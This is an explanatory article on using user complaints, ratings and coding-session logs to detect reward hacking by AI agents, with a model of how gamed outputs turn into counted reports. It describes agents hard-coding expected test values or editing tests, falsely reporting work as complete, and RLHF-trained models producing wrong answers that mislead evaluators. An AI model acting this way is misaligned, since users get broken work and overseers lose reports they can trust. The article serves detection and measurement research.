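# User complaints and bug reports as evidence of gamed AI behavior

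## How does a gamed output become a user complaint?

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming or gaming, is behavior in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. In the laboratory, developers can catch it by comparing the model's work with known answers. After release, they mostly lack such answers and rely on user reports, which are signals that users choose to send, such as a thumbs-down, a bug report, an angry post, or a chat message saying that a fix did not work. Several things have to happen before a gamed output leads to a complaint that the developer counts as being about gaming, and most of them can easily fail to happen.

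### The score and the thing it stands for

Developers shape a model's behavior partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes responses like the high-rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, where the scores are meant to measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. No program can measure helpfulness directly from a text, so developers use a proxy reward, which is something measurable that usually goes along with helpfulness.

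Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent (an AI model that edits files and runs commands) for a function that computes postage from a parcel's weight and destination. The project contains three tests, each of which runs the function on one parcel and compares the result with the correct price. The agent was rewarded in training for passing tests like these, and the owner now uses the same kind of test to check its work. The agent can pass all three tests by implementing the actual postage rates. It can also pass them by copying the expected prices from the test file into a function that recognizes those three parcels and returns a fixed amount for everything else.

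Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) calls this trick hard-coding, and uses "special-casing" for the milder fault of writing code too narrow to work beyond the tests. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that pools eleven public datasets, classifies the trick as "hardcoded lookup". In its example, an agent that has to group documents into clusters instead writes in the cluster numbers that the evaluation expects.

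*Countdown-Code* (2026) states the definition formally. Its tasks are arithmetic puzzles in which the model can edit both its solution and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "true" and 0 otherwise, while the true reward depends on whether the model has solved the puzzle. An attempt counts as gaming if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) summarizes an older formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. Because a complaint concerns a single output rather than the relationship between two scores, the *Countdown-Code* definition is the one that matters here.

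To apply it, somebody must know the true reward. A trustworthy verdict on whether an output did what the user wanted is called ground truth, and *Countdown-Code* uses arithmetic because its ground truth is exact and easy to compute. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, note that every benchmark example comes with a labeled answer, while the millions of interactions in a released product do not. The shop owner asked for a postage function because none existed, so there was nothing to compare the result with. Running the tests again doesn't settle the question either, since the agent has already passed them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests can show that code passes but not how the agent arrived at it. The agent may have altered the tests or copied the original fix from the project's history.

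### Where user reports come from

A thumbs rating takes the least effort to send and records one yes-or-no judgment, often with more context than the user might expect. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, excluding raw content from connected services such as Google Drive. A rating can also send the whole conversation to OpenAI, even when the user has opted out of training. The rating doesn't include a reason, so a thumbs-down on the postage function could mean wrong prices, ugly code or a slow reply.

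Users also rarely rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 programmers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks, and found thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns (a turn is one user message and its response). A developer can also turn the ratings themselves into a proxy reward, as OpenAI did in a 2025 update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew because the model flattered users.

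Some coding agents also let users send feedback with a typed command. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, `/feedback` sends the full conversation, including code, and can also open an issue on a public page, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Such a report would be close to ideal evidence about the postage function, because the transcript contains the three copied prices. But the command is off by default for customers who reach the model through several large cloud platforms. The short satisfaction survey still runs there, and it records only a rating unless the user separately agrees to upload the transcript.

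Claude also drafts feedback reports itself, for instance when a tool keeps failing or the user points out a mistake. Anthropic receives a draft only if the user sends it. A draft sent straight from the notification card never includes the conversation, so Anthropic gets only Claude's account of its own failure.

Support tickets are private and written in the customer's own words, and staff can reply with questions. The tickets tend to describe the damage, such as a week of undercharged orders, but not the code that caused it. A social media post may include a striking screenshot, but it seldom includes the full prompt, the files or the model version. Its shares and replies measure its audience and are a poor guide to how many people had the same problem.

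Public bug trackers hold longer descriptions, and anyone can read and add to them, but they also contain much besides bug reports. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 14,804 issues in the tracker for Claude Code, including feature requests. Of these, 3,536 were closed issues with a bug label. The difference between those figures doesn't show how many reports were mistaken, because the study excluded open bugs. The researchers then checked the 3,536 issues by hand and removed duplicates, which left 2,343, about a third fewer.

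Users also push back, which means they object inside the conversation. The shop owner types that every heavy parcel costs the same in order to get the function fixed, without thinking of telling the AI company. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to public logging. They counted corrections, rejections and failure reports as pushback and found it in 45.7% of turns. The Google study used a different population and definition, so the gap between 45.7% and 0.6% does not measure any one thing, but it suggests that users express much of their dissatisfaction without ever using a rating button.

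When a user pushes back during a session, a developer with permission to read the logs can see the objection in context. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used pushback to study 20,574 coding sessions, notes that users who quietly reject an output or fix the code by hand leave no objection in the log. Users tend to object when an agent breaks an explicit instruction but tend to fix small coding errors without comment, so pushback underrepresents those errors.

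### From the event to the count

The prevalence, *p*, is the share of all interactions in which the model games its task. It is not zero. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in task specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially. But those tests used purpose-built environments, so they do not give the value of *p* for a shop owner's requests.

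In the example, the model has gamed the tests, and the owner sees three passes. The problem stays hidden until somebody prices a fourth parcel. The visibility, *v*, is the probability that the user notices a problem when the model has gamed. The user only has to see that a price looks wrong, not understand why. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that said it had repaired a database with missing tables. The user restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent discovered that its routine was discarding every database command only after it was challenged. That may have been an honest mistake, but a user would notice a problem with a hard-coded function in the same way, through a check they happened to make.

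After noticing the problem, the owner may write the ten missing lines by hand and tell nobody. The reporting probability, *r*, is the probability that a user who notices the problem reports it. It depends heavily on the channel, since an objection in the chat helps the user immediately, while a bug report takes time and may bring no benefit.

Suppose the owner does write in to say, "Postage is wrong for heavy parcels." A reasonable employee would file this under calculation errors, because the complaint shows only that an answer was wrong. An agent that honestly misread the tariff could have produced the same price. To file the complaint correctly, someone has to open the code and find the three copied prices. The recognition probability, *k*, is the probability that the developer correctly classifies such a report as gaming. Even the full conversation often doesn't reveal the cause. Tang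 and colleagues could not determine a cause for 26.85% of the breakdowns they studied, or for 48.17% of those in which the agent had misreported its own work.

Reports can be wrongly counted as gaming, too. An exasperated user may accuse the model of cheating over an ordinary bug, or an automatic classifier may label a neutral message as a report of cheating. The false-report rate, *f*, is the rate at which interactions without gaming produce reports that the developer counts as gaming. Automatic sorting can raise *f* a lot. When Tang and colleagues used a language model to extract breakdowns of every kind from their logs, it returned 29,896, and a second pass kept only 16,118 of them. One recurring mistake was to flag behavior that the extracting model classified as bad but the user had not minded.

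The complaint rate, *c*, is the number of user reports counted as being about gaming, divided by all interactions. If each interaction yields at most one counted report, then

*c* = *p* · *v* · *r* · *k* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

The first term is the fraction of all interactions that the model gamed, times the fraction of those that users noticed, times the fraction of those that they reported, times the fraction of those that the developer recognized. The steps need not be independent, because each probability already takes the previous step as given. The second term is the fraction of interactions without gaming, 1 − *p*, times the rate *f* at which they produce mistaken complaints. When gaming is rare, 1 − *p* is close to one and this term is close to *f*, so a false-report rate that looks negligible can account for most of the count.

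Of the six quantities, only *c* can come directly from the developer's records, and its value depends on what counts as an interaction. For example, the thumbs ratings that Nam and colleagues found on 0.6% of turns appeared in 2% of conversations.

Rearranging the equation gives *c* = *f* + *p* · (*v* · *r* · *k* − *f*), which is a straight line in *p* if the other quantities stay constant. A developer can therefore use the complaint rate to track prevalence only if they know *v*, *r*, *k* and *f*, or have good reason to think them stable. Even then, the complaint rate can fall as gaming increases. This happens if gamed outputs, which tend to look finished, draw fewer counted complaints than honest work does (*v* · *r* · *k* smaller than *f*).

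Morandi and Viswanathan had the same difficulty estimating a broader quantity, the share of responses that satisfy users. They simulated sparse feedback on a public dataset and treated GPT-4's scores as the truth. Without outside information about feedback rates, their statistical models missed the true share by 22 to 33 percentage points, because many combinations of quality and feedback rate fit the same counts equally well.

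### Existence, change and prevalence

A developer who only wants to show that a behavior exists needs just one report, provided someone can check it. A transcript containing the copied prices proves that the agent hard-codes at least sometimes, whatever the values of *v*, *r*, *k* and *f*. Yang and colleagues used complaints in this way to study false or unsupported claims in agents' accounts of their own work. They started with 1,221 annotated cases of misreporting and kept the 297 in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected it. Those cases were enough to distinguish eleven kinds of unfaithful claim.

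Showing that a behavior has changed requires counts over time and reason to believe that the users, the reporting channels and the way complaints are sorted stayed much the same. Tang and colleagues report that breakdowns per user turn declined between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share in which agents misreported their own work grew. Because breakdowns became less frequent overall, the larger share doesn't necessarily mean that misreporting became more frequent. They also caution that the models and the mix of tools changed over the same months.

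Complaints are the wrong starting point for estimating how common a behavior is, because cases nobody complains about never enter the collection. To estimate prevalence, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random instead of relying on their 297 cases. They took one work report from each session that had one and checked its claims against the record of what the agent had done. Of the 435 reports within the study's scope, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. That figure cannot stand in for *p*, because an unfaithful claim is not the same thing as a gamed output. But the same procedure can be used for gamed outputs. It is a random audit, in which interactions are chosen without regard to whether anyone complained and then carefully checked.

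## What gamed behavior have user reports brought to light?

Users catch gaming most easily when it leaves visible evidence they can check. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude for a web page that would run SLOCCount, a Perl program that counts lines of code, in the browser. The page seemed to work, and because he was on his phone he put it online without reviewing it. When he examined it later, he found that Claude had given up on running the Perl program and had rewritten it in JavaScript.

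Willison could settle the question by looking at the code because his request named the program to run. Someone who asked only for "a page that counts lines of code" would have had less reason to check the code and less to complain about.

NIST, the US standards agency, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified found agents searching a project's version history for information about its future state. This benchmark tests whether agents can fix bugs in real codebases. It uses bugs that programmers have already fixed, so a later version of the project can contain the answer. These users were evaluating agents, so they had much more reason to study how an agent reached its result than a customer who wants a working postage function has.

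Repetition also helps, because a user who sees the same shortcut in three projects can describe a pattern that other people can try to reproduce, whereas one wrong price looks like a slip. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, a session with a breakdown was followed by another in the same project 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Some of that difference may come from the users, since a strict programmer will object in session after session.

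### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the special-cased tests

Anthropic knew that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed tests before any customer could report it. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, released with the model in February 2025, describes the behavior. In agentic coding environments such as Claude Code, the model typically tried general solutions first, ran the tests and debugged the failures. After repeated failures, it sometimes wrote code that returned the expected test values directly, or changed the tests to match its own output. It often, but not always, added a comment marking the special case.

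Automated classifiers, programs that label text, detected this pattern in training transcripts after user testing had missed it. Anthropic explains that the behavior was infrequent in normal use and appeared mostly after several failed attempts at a programming task. The company then partially mitigated the behavior before launch. It also used classifiers to examine the model's written reasoning in 9,833 conversations on varied prompts and found no reward hacking there, which fits the explanation that the behavior needed particular circumstances.

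Customers may find gamed behavior that testers missed, because a released model has far more users. Suppose a model special-cases tests in one session out of 2,000. Testers who run 500 sessions have a 78% chance of never encountering it, while a million sessions after release would contain about 500 cases. Some of those customers would open the code, and a comment reading "special case for test" would be strong evidence that the model had gamed the test.

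Programmers complained about this kind of behavior in 2025. One described an assistant that responded to failing tests by deleting the test file. Such complaints add examples from real work, but users did not discover the special-casing, since Anthropic had already described it when it released the model.

Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 acknowledged that the tendency had been particularly pronounced in the earlier model. Anthropic had responded with better classifiers, reviewers trained to recognize reward hacks, training environments that were harder to game, and new evaluations. Its list of changes doesn't mention customer complaints, though they may have added to the pressure for a fix.

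The new evaluations measured gaming in three settings. For the first, Anthropic chose difficult coding problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to game, after checking that each had a reasonable honest solution. It scored the results with a classifier and hidden tests. For the second, it wrote Claude Code tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, for instance because a test contained a bug. Each model attempted these tasks with and without an instruction to avoid hard-coding and to report any unreasonable task or incorrect test. Finally, Anthropic tracked gaming in two of its training environments.

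| Share of attempts counted as gaming | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems prone to gaming, classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Problems prone to gaming, hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, no added instruction | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to hard-code | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| Training environment 1 | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Training environment 2 | 4% | 2% | 2% |

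Anthropic reports average decreases of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. In September 2025 it corrected the results for the impossible tasks, which raised the reported rate for Opus 4 with the added instruction from 5% to 19%. A simple average of the six corrected rates gives a decrease of about 61% for Opus 4.

These figures are good evidence that the newer models gamed less under the same conditions, but they don't measure how often customers in the spring of 2025 received special-cased functions. A model can't honestly pass an impossible task, and few customers set one deliberately. The problems prone to gaming also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a disadvantage, because Anthropic chose them based on that model's failures.

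One published transcript shows how a customer might have discovered gamed output. The task was to write a function that computes integrals, and one of its four tests expected a wrong value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution, failed the faulty test, and then hard-coded the answers to all four. In its closing message, it reported that all the tests had passed and listed "special cases for the test examples" third among four features. Opus 4 also special-cased the faulty test when it had no instruction against doing so, but it noted that the expected value appeared to be incorrect. A customer who read either message to the end could have caught the problem, though Opus 4's note was much harder to miss. A model that discloses its shortcuts more clearly could therefore draw more complaints per gamed output even while it games less.

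### What programmers object to

Conversation logs offer a broader view than individual cases. Baumann and colleagues collected the SWE-chat sessions through Entire.io, an opt-in tool that records each session and links it to the code the developer eventually saved to the project. The first release, in April 2026, held about 6,000 sessions, and users objected to the agent's work or interrupted it in 44% of turns. By September the collection had more than tripled in size, and the figure was 50.2%, or the 45.7% already mentioned if interruptions don't count. The number of contributing projects had also grown, from 205 to 707, so the increase does not show that any given group of users had become less satisfied.

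Most of this pushback may have nothing to do with gaming. Some users correct the agent, for example by pointing out a data field it overlooked, and others reject its work by undoing or refusing it. Failure reports are closer to evidence of gaming. In one, the agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. Users pushed back about as often when the agent had written virtually all the code as when they had written it themselves, so leaving the coding to an agent evidently does not stop people from objecting to what they can see of the result.

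Sessions that ended badly may be missing from the collection, because the log never reaches the public project if a user throws away all of the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could lower their average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2.

Tang and colleagues combined 5,785 of the SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers had exported with SpecStory, a chat history tool, and published with their code. This gave them 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. They counted a case as misalignment only if the agent departed from what the developer asked for or intended and the developer corrected it or pushed back, so they did not count bad work that nobody objected to.

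GPT-5.4 read each session in full, because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. It recorded each breakdown with supporting quotations, then checked those quotations in a second pass and discarded 13,778 records. In 58% of the discarded records, the accusation against the agent depended on something missing from the log. The most common error of this kind was accusing the agent of skipping a task that it might have done without the log recording it. Anyone looking for gaming in chat logs has the same difficulty, because honest work that wasn't logged can be mistaken for skipped work.

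Two experts then checked a random sample of 200 of the remaining 16,118 records and judged 93% to be genuine breakdowns (95% confidence interval, 89% to 96%). This percentage is the study's precision. They also reviewed 30 sessions for missed cases and rated the coverage at 1.77 out of 2. These are good results for automatic sorting, but they concern only whether the study found the developers' objections. The 93% is not the share of records that describe gaming, or the share of all failures that the study found.

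The commonest complaint, in 38.33% of breakdowns, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint. Misreading the developer's intent accounted for 26.95%, and faulty code for 17.82%. Inaccurate self-reporting, in which the agent misstates the status of its own work, appeared in 22.58%. (A breakdown can belong to more than one category.)

Of these categories, inaccurate self-reporting is the closest to gaming, and users can be effective critics of it because they can spot a false claim without knowing how the agent was trained. In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify that a task was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place and the feature was functionally complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and immediately got an error about a missing database column. The agent's claim was false, but the researchers marked the cause of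 the breakdown as undeterminable, so the agent may have gamed the request or made an honest mistake.

In more than a quarter of the self-reporting cases, the agent had also violated a constraint, and it reported that it had met the developer's condition despite visible evidence that it had not. Users can check a result against an explicit condition, much as Willison could with his request for a particular program.

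Developers mostly objected because they wanted the work corrected. In 90.50% of breakdowns, the only harm was extra effort and lost trust, and only 11 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse. Just 1,504 breakdowns had a resolution recorded in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself without prompting.

The share of breakdowns that involved misreporting grew over time, but a change in where people used agents could account for much of that growth. Misreporting made up 26.66% of breakdowns at the command line and 20.36% in code editors, and the command-line sessions came disproportionately from the later months. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, the share still rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

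The researchers describe several other limits. Their data come from people who publish their logs, which overrepresents early adopters and leaves out most private and corporate work. The data also leave out failures that developers work around without mentioning them. Language models assigned the labels, and on a sample of 100 records, their labels for the type of breakdown matched the experts' 84% of the time.

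### Why a share of complaints is not a rate of gaming

Of developers' visible objections, 22.58% involved an agent's misleading account of its own work. The figure doesn't measure how much of their work agents misreport, or in what share of sessions they do so.

Suppose that over some period agents produce 100 false success claims and 100 small coding errors. Developers object to 60 of the false claims, because the feature visibly fails, and to 20 of the coding errors, because the rest are quicker to fix by hand. False claims then make up 75% of the complaints although the two problems are equally common. In general, if each problem produces at most one complaint and the sorting is perfect, the share of complaints that concern problem *i* is

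*p<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>i</sub>* · *r<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*p<sub>j</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>* · *r<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>i</sub>*, *v<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>i</sub>* are the prevalence, visibility and reporting probability of problem *i*, and the sum runs over every kind of problem. The share can rise because the problem became more common, because users became better at spotting it, or because some other problem went away. If better models eliminated 50 of the 100 coding errors, developers would object to only 10 of the remaining 50, and false claims would rise to 86% of complaints even though the number of false claims stayed the same.

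The 22.58% corresponds to about 3,640 breakdowns. Even if each had occurred in a different session, they would affect at most 18% of the 20,574 sessions. This figure excludes false claims that nobody challenged, and the number of those is unknown.

Researchers can also look for misreporting without waiting for a user to object. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organization Transluce used a language model to judge SWE-chat sessions, whether or not the user had complained, and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of them. The random audit by Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of agents' work reports. These results don't contradict each other or the 22.58%, because Transluce counted sessions and included only severe cases, Yang and colleagues counted work reports and included minor cases, and Tang and colleagues counted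 objections.

### Could automated judges replace users?

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) tested whether feedback helps models correct errors that they would otherwise leave in place. The study suggests that developers would lose something by having a language model grade every output instead of relying on user reports, even though those reports are sparse and uneven.

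Researchers began with 500 difficult prompts, including programming, mathematics and logic problems, and a strong model's answers to them. Another model planted errors in the answers, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing an essential detail. This produced 2,000 flawed answers with known errors. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with and without a simulated user comment explaining the fix. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 49.2% to 80.8% for Qwen3-8B. In 1,000 examples from real conversations, where people had objected in their own words, the gain was 16 to 27 percentage points.

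Less detailed comments also helped. Comments that only identified the problem added 6 to 17 points, and those that said only that the answer was wrong added 3 to 10. A thumbs-down conveys about as much as the second kind, so even a rating without a comment can help a model that gets another try.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the revisions without seeing the comments. They focused on pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so that revision was the right choice, and they counted ties as errors. On the planted errors, the judge chose correctly in 80.9% of the pairs from Qwen3-8B but only 54.6% of those from Gemini 3 Flash. On the real conversations, it chose correctly in 54% and 34% of the pairs, respectively.

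The judge tended to reward changes in style over corrections of substance. It also shared some blind spots with the models it was judging. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time for errors it needed the user's comment to fix.

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. The researchers again used Gemini 3.1 Pro, this time showing it the feedback, to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem. Human checks agreed well with its verdicts on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). The 34% and 54% therefore depend on verdicts that may be wrong. The planted errors were ordinary mistakes, so the study doesn't directly measure how well judges detect gaming.

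It still gives a reason not to replace users with a general-purpose judge. A judge closely related to the model is most likely to miss the errors that the model itself cannot detect. Using such a judge to assign rewards would make matters worse, because a model could then earn a good score by polishing an answer's style without fixing the error, which would itself be gaming.

Judges are more useful when they are told what to look for. Anthropic's classifiers detected special-casing that human testers had missed, and once given the relevant comment, Gemini 3.1 Pro could confirm that a planted error had been repaired. A developer who receives one well-documented complaint about copied test values can write a classifier for that trick and run it on sessions in which nobody complained.

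## Which gamed outputs do users fail to notice?

A developer can write a classifier only for a trick that somebody has already noticed, and gamed outputs are harder to notice than most mistakes. When a program crashes, it prints an error message that both the user and the agent can read. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, agents corrected 20.21% of malformed commands and similar execution errors without prompting, compared with 2.99% of breakdowns overall, counting only breakdowns whose resolution appeared in the logs. A gamed output produces no such message because by definition it has passed a check, and a user who repeats that check will see it pass again.

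Training also tends to remove the mistakes that are easiest to see. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to a set of questions, and the checker used in training catches 60 of them. The model learns to avoid most of the errors the checker catches, and later gives only 50 wrong answers to the same questions, of which the checker catches 10. A user who relies on the same check would now notice 20% of the wrong answers instead of 60%, even if the model has learned no new ways to hide errors. If training also rewards it for disguising errors, the number that pass the check rises above 40.

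### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on human evaluators. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly, usually using a second model that predicts their ratings. The researchers showed people outputs from before and after RLHF and asked them to judge whether each was correct.

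In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether the program was correct. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

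For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model on predicted human judgments of similar answers and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to do the same, so they built a reward that imitated the students' testing habits. In a pilot study, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

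| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the model's outputs after training, although the share that was correct hardly rose. The last two columns give the evaluators' false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so easier questions can't explain the rise in this rate. Laziness can't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

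The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the student's tests, even though the model had never seen them. These programs also had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions. The students found them hard to read and relied more on running simple tests, the kind of check the model had learned to pass.

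When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from the gap between the reward and the real goal, not from reinforcement learning in general.

In the programming task, the share of wrong programs that students declined to approve fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. This share is a laboratory counterpart of visibility, *v*, which could be higher or lower for customers. The students knew they were looking for errors and had money at stake, while a customer may only skim the result but can also use the program for weeks. The models were also very small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and only ten people judged the programs, so the experiment is better evidence of how training can hide errors than of how often it does so today.

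*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports parts of this account. It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. Unverified claims and three other kinds of misleading language also became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. That experiment counted misleading language, whereas Wen and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers.

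Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures of every kind in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. A language model judged that 62,557 of them contained a failure, and that in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. But 63% of all the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign in 50%. Even some of those users may have noticed the failure and left without mentioning it.

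Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original questions. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. The vast majority of failures still counted as invisible, but this means little because no user replied to the new answers.

### What agents claim about their own work

A user who doesn't read the code often relies on the agent's closing message. Yang and colleagues examined such messages starting from users' objections and, separately, from a random sample.

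Tang and colleagues labeled 1,221 breakdowns as inaccurate self-reporting. The 297 cases that began with an objection came from this set and contained 395 disputed claims. In all 297, the agent had admitted or corrected the error.

An agent's admission is weak evidence by itself, because a model may give in to a mistaken user. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that genuine correction and sycophantic surrender look the same from the outside. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each claim with the record of the agent's actions. The record was clear enough for them to classify 339 claims, and they left the other 56 unresolved.

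Of the 339 claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated the task's success. In 110 of these, the agent called something complete or correct when a required part was missing or wrong. In 71 it promised behavior under conditions that the code didn't handle, and in 56 it treated an edit or a narrow check as proof that a feature worked. Two claims fell into more than one of these groups. The remaining categories were misreported observations (13.3% of claims), faulty technical explanations (12.4%) and work or evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version (8.3%), again with some overlap.

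Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the request the user was waiting on had not changed. The user noticed because the request's page still showed conflicts. Another agent said a fix was running in production and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version, which was still running. A user who saw only that the service was up would have had little reason to doubt the agent.

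A false claim can take time to resolve even when the user catches it. Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.29 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.57). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions.

In the random audit, Yang and colleagues looked for unfaithful claims whether or not anyone had challenged them, and found at least one in 162 of 435 work reports (37.24%). The 500 sessions had yielded 467 reports, but the researchers excluded 16 as out of scope and 16 more that they couldn't classify as in or out of scope. One researcher compared the remaining reports with the records, and another verified the results. Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

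The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record supported, so some of these claims may have been true by luck. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. With 435 reports, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat, partly because a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than the only report from a short one.

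The record may reveal much of what users miss. GPT-6 Astra found 59.71% of the unfaithful claims when the researchers asked it to look for them. With instructions based on the categories from the first part of the study, it found 86.98%, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with this detector, which would inflate its score. Omissions are probably harder to catch than false claims. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that automated judges struggled to detect "lying by omission" because they had to check the entire transcript for something that wasn't there.

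An unfaithful claim need not be reward gaming. One agent added four items to a project's to-do list and reported that the list had grown from 6 items to 14. The correct total was 10, and nothing suggests that the wrong number helped the agent pass any check. Gaming can also occur without an unfaithful claim, since the agent that copied the postage prices can truthfully report that all three tests passed. The 37.24% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the prevalence of gaming, *p*.

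Training could still have caused some false reports. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a project in which a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model began inserting assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making the predictions more accurate. No one has tested whether coding agents learned to overstate their success in the same way.

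### How many false reports go unchallenged?

The two parts of the study can't be combined to calculate how many unfaithful reports nobody challenges. One part contains reports that users challenged, and the other shows how often reports are unfaithful.

The first difficulty is that Yang and colleagues don't say how many sessions the 1,221 breakdowns came from. Tang and colleagues found about 3,640 cases of inaccurate self-reporting in 20,574 sessions. Yang and colleagues started from about a third of those cases, probably the ones from the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions, since they worked only with that collection.

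Even with a firm session count, the two figures would be in different units. The 1,221 is a count of episodes in which a developer objected, and one session can contain several. The 37.24% is a share of work reports, with one report taken from each session. Estimating the number of unfaithful reports would require knowing how many reports the sessions contain in total, since a session can contain more than one.

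The two parts also count different things. The random sample includes any unfaithful claim the researchers identified, however small, while the 1,221 include only problems that a developer raised. The 297 cases leave out challenges that the agent didn't concede, along with some whose source material was missing. Neither number is a count of challenged unfaithful reports. The random sample also leaves out sessions that Yang and colleagues had already used to develop their methods, which may have removed many sessions with known challenges. These figures therefore can't be used to estimate the share of unfaithful reports that goes unchallenged.

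A better approach would be to read the rest of the sessions that produced the 162 unfaithful reports and count how many of the reports drew an objection, which Yang and colleagues don't report. Dividing that count by 162 would estimate *v* · *r* for unfaithful reports, the probability that a user both notices the problem and objects to it. Estimating *v* and *r* separately would require asking the users who didn't object what they had noticed.

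### When a gamed output comes to light

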